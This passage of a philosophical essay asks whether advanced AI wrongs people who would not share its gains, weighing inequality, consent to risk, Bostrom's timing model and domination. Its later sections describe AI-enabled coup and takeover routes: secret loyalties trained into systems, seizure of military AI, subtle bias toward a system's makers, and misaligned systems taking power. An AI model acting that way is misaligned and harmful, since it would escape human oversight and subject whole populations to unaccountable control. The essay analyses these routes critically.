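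The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) also describes relational egalitarians, who care less about equal shares than about people living together as equals, without hierarchy or subordination. Suppose the owner's rise to 1,000 allowed him to order the other nine around. They would have lost something that mattered to them, and stopping AI would help them, so the levelling-down objection wouldn't apply. Because this complaint is about power, anyone who makes it has to show that the owner's income would give him power over the others.

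### What to compare the outcome with

The comparisons so far have been between AI and today's world. Suppose a fairer AI transition were also possible, in which the nine would reach 40 and the owner 700. Perhaps because taxes discouraged some investment, the total would be 1,060, a little below the 1,108 of the unshared transition in which the nine reach 12. A utilitarian would slightly prefer the unshared version, but the shared version is far better under the difference principle and on the priority view with either weighting.

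If the nine end up at 12, they have each gained 2 compared with today's world and lost 28 compared with the fairer transition, so a defender of AI who cites the gain and a critic who cites the loss are both right. Parfit observes about Rawls's principle that whether an inequality harms the worst-off group depends on what alternatives were possible. A follower of Rawls could accept an AI transition that left the nine at 12 if nothing better was available, but call it unjust if they could have had 40.

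Which alternatives to compare depends on who is deciding. A legislator who can pass a tax should compare 12 with 40. An engineer with a job offer usually can't bring about either outcome, so she has to ask what difference her own refusal would make. A voter has less influence than the legislator but more than the engineer. A moratorium would keep the nine at 10 for now, and it might make the fairer transition more or less likely.

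People may also have a claim to a certain amount, whatever the alternatives are. If each of the nine had a right to 30, then 12 would leave each of them 18 short, even though it is more than today's 10. How much they could claim is a separate question. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) imagines a world economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, and estimates that 5% of its output would be enough to pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. If a state became rich enough, giving away 0.1% of its income instead of nothing could matter a great deal, and giving 10% instead of 1% could matter much less. Incumbents could keep 95% of output in such a world while hardly anyone was poor. An egalitarian would still have strong reason to object to that division, but someone who held the priority view would have little.

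### Whether everyone is entitled to benefit

The most direct argument for such a claim is in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026) by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two Google DeepMind researchers writing in their own name. They argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them. In their view, a theoretical opportunity to benefit is not enough, and people must receive goods or services they can really use, or a share of the money.

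Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions, obstetric forceps and the seat belt. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding it under the sheets while they worked. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device that he had invented independently, and within a decade it was part of standard medical practice. By contrast, after Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

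They offer five arguments for the entitlement, and they don't claim that any one of them is enough by itself.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights starts with the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. They argue that people have a right to basic goods such as health care and education, and so have a claim to any technology that is the only way, or the best practical way, to provide them. They accept that AI mostly doesn't meet this condition yet, and that the claim ends once basic needs are met. It therefore couldn't justify a complaint from someone who was comfortable but far poorer than the technology's owners.

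The argument from squandered potential has no such limit. If people can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it, and the developers of a powerful technology are often in that position. One objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the expense is small compared with the possible benefit to the world. That reply will satisfy only people who judge the size of a sacrifice relative to the good it achieves, and some philosophers hold that a large sacrifice is too much to demand however much good it does.

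The argument from birth is that people's life chances depend unfairly on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. Access to new technology strongly affects which countries prosper, so, on this argument, the people who control the technology should use it to make life chances fairer. Of the five arguments, this one depends most directly on a belief in equality, so it is the most exposed to the levelling-down objection. If halting AI made rich countries poorer, it would narrow the gap without saving any children's lives.

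The argument from the "global tree of knowledge" rests on the principle that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back. AI developers rely on centuries of mathematics, schools and power grids that the public paid for, a vast amount of writing by other people, and the miners who dig up the minerals in their hardware. It's less clear that a fisher on a remote island has contributed to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits.

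Finally, they argue that the world economy is unjust. Hardly anyone can opt out of its rules, and powerful states enforce them in ways that often keep poor countries poor. Those who have benefited from an unjust system, or who have the power to correct it, should help correct it, and AI companies fit both descriptions.

### The rights of inventors

The most fundamental objection is that the owners of AI are entitled to what they earn. Arneson's *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* calls Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) the canonical statement of this kind of libertarianism. Nozick argued that it's a mistake to ask how goods should be distributed as if nobody already owned them, because whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. If investors put in money that was rightfully theirs, engineers accepted their salaries and customers chose to pay, then the owner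 may keep his 1,000, and the welfare figures for the ten people are irrelevant to whether the outcome is just. A libertarian who accepted this would also object to a ban on AI, since it would forbid those voluntary agreements.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that inventors may deserve more than other people for their effort, skill and investment, and that some reward is needed to keep invention going. But they reject a right to exclusive benefit. A property right imposes a duty on everybody else to leave the thing alone, and they think it is hard to explain how one person could create such a duty simply by inventing something. It is harder still if other people helped to produce the invention or have their own claims to it.

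Nozick also argued against the kind of debt that the tree of knowledge is supposed to create. He held that people who give you a benefit you never asked for and can't avoid can't then demand payment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to build products they can sell, rather than receiving it passively. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how much the companies owe, and they already give something back through wages, taxes and useful products.

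Even a successful reply to Nozick would not establish that the gains should be shared equally. Parfit points out that showing the rich have no special claim to their advantages "only clears the decks" for redistribution. A utilitarian could agree that the owner has no right to 1,000 and still let him keep it if that made the total as large as possible.

### From a duty to share to a reason not to build

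Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that developers and governments should share the benefits of advanced technology, but they don't argue that anyone should refrain from building it. An argument against building it would be a greater threat to their employer's business. A company could also find their standard convenient, since they allow that selling a product widely at affordable prices may sometimes be enough. However, they doubt that markets alone will spread the benefits of advanced AI far enough, and two billion people still have no internet access. Their employment is a reason to notice what they left out, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong.

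The forceps case shows how different the two conclusions are. The Chamberlens did wrong by hiding their invention, but if they had never invented it, the mothers and babies they saved would have been worse off and nobody else would have been better off. Similarly, an AI company that intended to keep its gains to itself could avoid breaking its duty to share by building nothing. But if building would have raised each of the nine from 10 to 12, they would be worse off than if the company had built.

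Two of the five arguments even count against halting AI. If AI became the best way to provide health care and education, stopping it would leave people's rights to them unmet. A permanent ban would deprive everyone of the technology's potential benefits, including people its owners would have left out.

An opponent of AI needs a further premise to get from a violated entitlement to a reason not to build it. One such premise could be that people would be worse off with AI whose benefits aren't shared than with no AI, as they are when the nine fall to 8. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains poor countries have made from world trade and deepen their poverty. If that is right, AI would harm a garment worker in Bangladesh, which gives her a much simpler complaint than an unfair share.

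Refusing to build now might also make sharing more likely later. Suppose that unshared AI would raise the nine from 10 to 12, while a halt would keep them at 10 unless it led to the fairer transition, which would raise them to 40. On average, they would do better with the halt if it had more than a 1 in 15 chance of leading to that transition. If the fairer transition would only raise them to 16, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 3. Both figures leave out the harm to people who would die or stay poor in the meantime.

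An opponent could also claim that people with a right to a share of AI's benefits may withhold permission until they get it. Joint owners of a field can forbid a harvest until they agree on how to divide it, and if AI is built on humanity's common knowledge, perhaps everyone has a similar veto. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to decide how a technology is governed. Knowledge also differs from a field, because a company that uses it leaves just as much for everyone else. An opponent therefore has to argue for the veto separately from the right to a share. Even then, the veto would support a halt only until the owners agreed to fair terms.

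## Risk for everyone, benefits for a few

People can object to advanced AI even if nobody owes them a share of the profits. A town's residents have no claim to a chemical plant's income, but they can object if the plant might poison them all. On the risk version of premise 2, the wrong is exposing people to grave danger so that others can gain.

### Estimates of the danger

Informed people disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Their own panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, would cause a catastrophe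 by 2030 without new precautions, though their definition of catastrophe includes events far less severe than extinction.

The panel thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers, governments and regulators had the most responsibility for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because the people best placed to prevent the harm would not suffer most of it. Extinction is an exception, since it would kill the head of an AI company along with everyone else. But the head of the company might expect a fortune for taking that risk, while most people might expect very little.

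### Ordinary risks and consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out a problem that Nozick raised for anyone who thinks people have a right not to be harmed. If the right not to be killed ruled out every act that made death slightly more likely, nobody could drive through a town without violating the rights of everyone in it. Permitting risks below a cutoff, such as one in a million, looks arbitrary, because people who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. Requiring consent doesn't help much either, because every resident could then veto anyone else's driving, and ordinary life would come to a halt.

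The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to face risks that other people create, with exceptions. Drivers endanger one another, and in exchange they can all get to work. Because modern life involves many risks and benefits, Hansson applies the same idea to society as a whole. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Cars and power stations can meet this standard without everyone's consent.

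Whether AI's risks are fair to people who gain little from it depends largely on whether we judge AI alone or together with other technologies. A defender of AI might argue that a farmer in Malawi already benefits from vaccines, phones and other products of a society that takes technological risks, and that AI is part of the same package. This is reasonable when the danger is small, since nobody can expect to gain from every machine that might hurt her. The argument is weaker if AI has, say, a 10% chance of killing her. A healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and it would take about 150 years at that rate to reach a 10% risk. The farmer could also keep the vaccines and the phone without AI.

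In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first. Häggström accepts that AI companies can't get informed consent, in the medical sense, from eight billion people, because giving each of them a veto would amount to a ban. He argues that the companies need democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

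In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström later asked for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Even that might not satisfy Hansson's criterion. If 60% of people expected to benefit and voted for AI, the other 40% could still face the danger without benefiting.

Häggström also discusses how much risk people should accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would tolerate the "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all.

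### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. They compare the strongest complaints individuals could make, and don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. But some contractualists judge a risky act by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante), and others by how people will foreseeably end up (ex post).

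Johann Frick defends the first approach with an example described in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Someone who cared only about one child would choose it for her, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Contractualists who look at outcomes would choose the safer vaccine, because the riskier one will almost certainly kill somebody, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who can't use a leg.

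Frick's argument doesn't justify every vaccine with the same death toll. Suppose a third vaccine would cure 999,000 children but was certain to fail 1,000 whose names the doctors already knew. Nobody could tell those 1,000 that the choice had been in their interest, so Frick would give everyone the safer vaccine instead. Similarly, his argument could support building advanced AI if doing so improved everyone's prospects, but not if some people could already see that they would get only the danger.

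Rüger doubts that it should matter so much whether we know who will lose. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 stronger boxes, disfiguring their occupants and lowering their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist would tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick would have to let the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why covering the boxes should make this right. If he is correct, an AI company can't justify endangering the people it will leave out by saying that nobody knows yet who they are.

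*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) focuses on cases where one group gets all the benefits of an activity and another faces only the risk. In one example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so we can expect about ten injuries. Air travel is acceptable if we judge by each person's prospects beforehand, because such a small risk is less of a burden than losing the chance to fly. But if we judge by outcomes, the people who lose a limb have a stronger complaint than any passenger would have if they couldn't fly.

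Endörfer thinks that injured people should receive compensation for the harm they actually suffer, and he argues that contractualists who look only at prospects can't explain why. Suppose $1 million would make up for losing an arm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing it would then call for only $1, and it would be callous to offer that to a farmer who had just lost his arm.

The risk of extinction differs from this in two ways. First, Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of killing nobody, no death is foreseeable, so even contractualists who look at outcomes might discount the harm by its probability. But a 10% chance of death is 100,000 times as large as the farmer's chance of injury. Second, nobody would be alive to pay or receive compensation if things went wrong. People could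 receive it only in advance, or as a guaranteed share of the benefits if things went well.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that doing without advanced AI is not the safe option it has seemed so far. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient who will otherwise die of the disease, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette.

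People have about 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would reverse aging, so that everyone's risk of death stayed at 0.07% a year, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, people can expect to live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97%.

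The figure depends heavily on the treatment for aging. If a successful launch added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Even when launching now is better than never launching, waiting until the system is safer may be better still. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research reduces it by 10% a year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about nine years, by which time the risk has dropped to 19%. If research reduced the risk by 90% a year, the best delay would be less than two years. If it reduced the risk by only 1% a year, waiting would lead to more deaths than the extra safety would prevent, so launching at once would be best.

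Bostrom adds that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, the best delay gets longer. He also expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

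### A long life for only some people

Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone gets the long life if the launch succeeds. He notes that the people who take part in a launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. The following calculation, which is not his, extends his model to allow for a few people capturing the benefits.

Let s be the share of people who get 1,400 years, while the rest keep 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 40 + 1,360s years. Launching raises the average if (1 − x) × (40 + 1,360s) is more than 40, that is, if x is below 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360s).

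| Share who get the long life | Number of people, out of 8 billion | Highest acceptable risk if the rest keep 40 years | If the rest fall to 30 years | If the rest keep 40 years, but extra years count for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | 97% | 97% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 800 million | 77% | 76% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 80 million | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 8 million | 3% | None | 0.5% |

In the fourth column, AI harms the people it leaves out, perhaps because they lose the income that pays for their food and medicine. Average life expectancy would then fall if fewer than about 0.7% of people got the long life, even with perfectly safe technology. In the last column, the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, so living four times as long is only twice as good. The thresholds would be lower still if some possible outcomes, such as servitude, were worse than death.

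All of these figures are averages, so they don't show who would benefit. If a lottery gave every person a 1% chance of the long life, everyone would have the same reason to accept a risk of up to 25%, and Frick's argument would apply. But if the 1% were a fixed group, such as the owners of the right assets, they would have reason to accept a risk of up to 97%, and people who knew they were excluded would have no reason to accept any. At a risk of 20%, that group's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,120 and everyone else's would fall to 32, even though the average would rise to about 43.

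That launch fails Hansson's criterion because it disadvantages 99% of the people it endangers. It is less clear whether contractualists should oppose it. They compare the size of individual burdens, and each excluded person loses 8 expected years if the launch goes ahead, while each winner loses more than 1,000 if it doesn't. To side with the excluded, contractualists would have to argue that a one-in-five chance of losing an ordinary lifespan is a heavier burden than missing out on an extraordinary one. Many people would find that plausible, but it doesn't follow from contractualism itself.

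Few people can be sure that they would be excluded, and even a small chance of inclusion can outweigh a large risk. A woman who agreed with Irving that the risk was 50% would need a 2.9% chance of the long life for a launch to increase her life expectancy. If she thought the risk was 3%, she would need less than 0.1%. These numbers depend on counting every year equally. Under the square-root rule, she would need about a 20% chance to accept a 50% risk.

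The length of the exclusion also matters. If the rich kept the treatment to themselves for 20 years and everyone then got it, the people who had to wait would still have a life expectancy of about 865 years at the launch, so they should accept a risk of up to 95%. Drugs usually become cheaper when their patents expire, and opponents of AI who rely on the risk version of the argument need to explain why this treatment would be different. Perhaps people without jobs couldn't afford even a cheap drug, or the owners would have some reason to withhold it.

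If only a few people capture the benefits, it is also worth waiting longer for safety. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for the average person was nine years. That rises to about 12 years if only a tenth of people get the long life, and to about 22 if only a hundredth do, by which time the risk is 5%. Someone who is certain to be excluded does best if the launch never happens.

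### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that people who are badly off have the most to gain from developing superintelligence quickly. Someone with an average of five years left to live has a 63% chance of dying during a five-year delay, compared with 8% for someone with an average of 60 years left. People whose lives are miserable also lose less if the launch goes wrong and gain more if it goes well. Anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, as the priority view does, should therefore want superintelligence sooner than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

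One objection is that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, so protecting the young from an early death matters more than giving the old extra centuries. Bostrom accepts that the best delay would be significantly longer if this were right, but he thinks the objection confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. They would presumably value further years even more if their youth were restored.

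The argument works only if the old, the sick and the poor receive the treatment. Suppose a poor woman has 30 years left and a rich man has 45. If both would get the long life, she should accept a risk of up to about 98%, and he should accept up to 97%. But if she has only a 1% chance of getting it, her limit drops to 31%, and at a 0.1% chance it drops to 4%, while his stays at 97%. The people with the most to gain from speed may then be rich people who are old or ill.

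The harm from delay changes in the same way. About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. A 0.8% risk of killing all eight billion people has about the same expected death toll, so the delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. If only 1% of those 62 million would have received the treatment, a reduction of more than 0.008 percentage points would be enough.

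### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but ignores most of what they want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, because showing that AI would lengthen people's lives isn't enough if they don't want to take the risk.

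Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. A grandmother might prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might want a faster launch for his parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström also cares about future generations, who would never exist if AI killed everyone. Bostrom's model gives their absence no weight because, as he says openly, he considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the wider question for later work.

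Häggström doesn't think this disclaimer is good enough. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry to build superintelligence, and the modest one that hurrying would be best if only the welfare of existing people mattered.

In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and stresses that other important factors would affect the best timing. He also says in the paper that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. In reply to critics online, he has said that he wouldn't defend exclusive concern for existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments come closer to acting on that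 concern than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. As for who should decide, he expects less than fully legitimate processes to settle the matter whatever philosophers say, so he is more interested in how people might influence the result.

This is a reasonable defense of studying one consideration at a time. But if other considerations matter too, the 97% figure can't show that launching at anything like that risk would be right.

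In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom remarks that the risk x could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would reject that trade, since the survivors' extra centuries do nothing for the people who die. People who know they will be excluded from the benefits can make the same complaint about a smaller risk, because longer lives for the AI's owners don't compensate them for the danger to their own lives.

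## When the benefit captured is power over others

An AI company could keep its systems safe, share the proceeds generously and still take something important from people. Suppose everyone on Earth gets the long life and the company pays every adult $100,000 a year. The company also runs the police, the courts and the news, and its founder can change any of this whenever he likes. He is a decent man who has never used his power to hurt anyone. On the freedom version of premise 2, people have still lost something, even though nearly all of them are richer and healthier.

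### The kindly master

Domination is the power to interfere with others at will. The philosopher Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the objection to it back to ancient Rome. In his account, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening any of these. An employer might be able to fire his workers for speaking out about the government but let them say what they like at election time. He still dominates them, even if he never fires anyone, because they can speak only with his permission.

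In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Mounk and Pettit discuss the Romans' test case, a slave with a gentle and easily fooled master. The slave can do almost anything he wants, but he still has a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods and so suffers less interference over time. If freedom meant being left alone, he would be growing freer. On Pettit's view, he becomes freer only if something limits what the master can do to him, and improving the master's character doesn't do that. Similarly, the founder of the AI company could study ethics and appoint wise advisers, but people would be freer only if, say, a court could overrule him.

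Not every imbalance of power amounts to domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier definition by Pettit, who describes domination as the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices. A company that refuses to write a customer's wedding speech has little power over her, because she can write it herself or use a rival's product. If the same company could cut off her income and medical care because of her politics, and she had nowhere else to turn, it would dominate her. By Pettit's test, people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A large market share doesn't prove domination, since customers may be able to leave, sue or vote for new rules.

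Philosophers disagree about whether well-known and reliable rules are enough to bring power under control, or whether the people affected must control it themselves. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. On either view, an income that the courts would make the AI company pay differs from a gift of the same amount.

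People can also live under domination without knowing it. Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, thinks subordination is the more serious wrong, and that it requires the people involved to be aware, in some way, of who has more power. He also thinks only a human being can be someone's superior. On his view, a founder who never used or welcomed his power might not subordinate people who never deferred to him, and his company couldn't subordinate anyone. Pettit's account fits fears about AI better, because some of the power in question would belong to organizations and might be hidden.

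### What people gain when they lose a master

The levelling-down objection doesn't apply to domination. If the owner in the example of the ten people could order the other nine around, halting AI would give them back their freedom. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that egalitarians should generally object to inequality because it can produce domination and servility, mark people as inferior and weaken their self-respect. He finds the claim that inequality is bad in itself obscure. Scanlon (2018), in *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, also treats rich people's control over others' lives as a separate reason to object to inequality.

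The nine might still prefer the master. Many people would accept a good deal of dependence if AI raised them to 200 and cured their children's diseases. Freedom from domination is one good among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community in which fair, well-known rules regulate life down to the tiniest detail. Nobody there is subject to anyone's whim, but most people wouldn't want to live there.

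Some philosophers doubt that domination is a separate evil. They think people who object to it really want to be safe from interference, so a master who was certain to stay kind would be harmless. But even they have reason to fear uncontrolled power if it lasts. If there were a 1% chance each year that a cruel ruler would replace a kind one, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 40%. People who lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, would have a 75% chance of seeing it even if the yearly risk were only 0.1%.

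### When nobody can refuse an order

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can delay paperwork. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders of projects and companies this large have to persuade many people that the plan is at least tolerable.

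Some invented numbers show how much protection this can give. If a coup needed 1,000 soldiers, and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of keeping it secret would be about 1 in 23,000. If AI did the soldiers' work and only 20 people had to know, the chance would be 82%. Real soldiers don't decide independently. They watch what the others do, and a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army stood aside. But a thousand copies of one AI system would be even less independent, since anyone who could make one copy obey could probably make them all obey.

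80,000 Hours describes several ways plotters could get control of military AI. Developers might train the systems to be loyal to a head of state instead of the law. A company might build in a secret loyalty to its own leaders, which the systems could pass on to later generations. A group with a large lead in hacking might take over or disable the systems. Coups are extremely rare in mature democracies, but until now they have always required human accomplices.

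A group could also become powerful without a coup. If a company began with 1% of world output and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have half the total after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. It would have to keep growing that much faster the whole time, and 80,000 Hours calls economic routes like this quite speculative. People who relied on AI for news and advice might not notice the company's growing power, because the systems could be subtly biased toward the companies that made them.

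Power of this kind could outlast any past dictatorship. If machines replaced soldiers as well as other workers, uprisings would be as ineffective as strikes. AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. A single group that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

The likelihood of any of this is very unclear. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but stresses how uncertain the problem's scope is. Experts it consulted disagree about which route to such concentration matters most. AI progress may be too gradual for any developer to gain a lasting lead. Most people who are powerful today would lose out if one small group took everything, so they have reason to resist. Anyone plotting to seize power might also hesitate to use AI that could turn on them.

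People planning a coup with AI would have good reason to hesitate. The early steps are much the same as in a takeover by AI itself. In both cases, someone builds superhuman systems, which then seize power, either for a small group or for themselves. In the online discussion of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a human attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use other people to keep them in check.

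A legal right to overrule AI might not be enough to prevent domination. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and sometimes do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such a power means little if people can't use it in practice, as might be the case with a system far more capable than they are. The usual remedies for domination, such as replacing officials or restructuring oversight, wouldn't remove that difference in capability. If so, the freedom objection applies even to a superintelligence that belonged to all of humanity, unless people found some way to contest its decisions.

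### Whether the powerful would be generous

People who debate AI on online forums often disagree about how a small group with complete power would treat everyone else. Optimists argue that generosity would cost such a group little. If AI made the economy 1,000 times as large as today's, paying everyone $40,000 a year would take only about 0.3% of output, so a ruler who kept 99% of output could still afford it.

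Optimists also think that complete security would make rulers less cruel. Dictators censor and torture people partly because they fear losing power, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this motive would disappear if nothing could threaten them. They also wouldn't need forced labor if machines did all the work better. Rulers who were ruthless while rising to power might behave quite well once they had nothing left to win.

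Pessimists reply that people desire to feel superior as well as to be kind. Kings have insisted on titles and bows that brought them no material benefit. With abundant resources, a ruler would give up little by being generous or cruel, so one with a slight taste for each could indulge both. Some powerless people might live in comfort under a kind ruler while others belonged to someone worse.

Online commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagree about how a dictator would treat humanity. One thinks that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people, whether love or fear, so a dictator would want to keep humanity alive. Another replies that a ruler who wants people to cower may treat them terribly, and might come to prefer AI companions to people. The second commenter also doubts that people become generous once they have enough,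 noting that air conditioning was once unimaginable but now seems a basic need in hot countries, and that most people in rich countries give little of their money to strangers.

History can't settle this, because every ruler so far has needed supporters. Conquerors may have spared people because they needed workers and allies, and tyrants may have killed people to protect themselves. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, which shows what a small group with unchecked power can do, but not how often such a group would do it. 80,000 Hours adds that people who seize power are likely to have other bad traits. It finds the optimists' arguments plausible enough to weigh but not very convincing.

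Even if the optimists are right, they have shown only that people would be well off. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that good ends are not enough to justify some people exercising power over others, because the power also has to be legitimate and properly authorized. People who had no recourse if a ruler stopped their payments would have good reason to flatter him, and to keep quiet about a cousin who had offended him and disappeared.

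### Whom an aligned system obeys

Alignment research can make this problem worse. The more reliably AI does what its controllers intend, the more useful it is to a controller who wants to dominate everyone else.

The blogger Tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, describes a dilemma for researchers who want humanity to survive. An authoritarian government is determined to build superintelligence and offers them jobs. If they refuse, it will hire less competent people, and the system may kill everyone. If they accept and succeed, they give the government control of the world. Tetraspace considers whether authoritarians would fail at alignment because they fire people who bring bad news. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko over the geneticists and failed to raise farm output, but he also employed competent physicists, and the Soviet Union got its atomic bomb.

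Whether to support research that makes a superintelligence more likely to obey its controllers depends on how likely they are to be tyrants and how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Suppose the research raises the chance of obedience from 50% to 80%, a superintelligence that doesn't obey kills everyone, and the controllers turn out to be tyrants one time in five. The research then adds 24 percentage points to the chance of a decent future and 6 to the chance of tyranny. If extinction counts as 0 and a decent future as 100, the research does good on balance unless tyranny is worse than −400. If the controllers were tyrants half the time, the threshold would be −100. Someone who thinks life under a tyrant is better than extinction should favor the research whatever the odds of tyranny.

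This assumes that alignment research doesn't affect who ends up in control. It might, because people plotting to seize power who now fear that AI would betray them could become bolder once it was obedient. The research could then increase the number of tyrants as well as their power.

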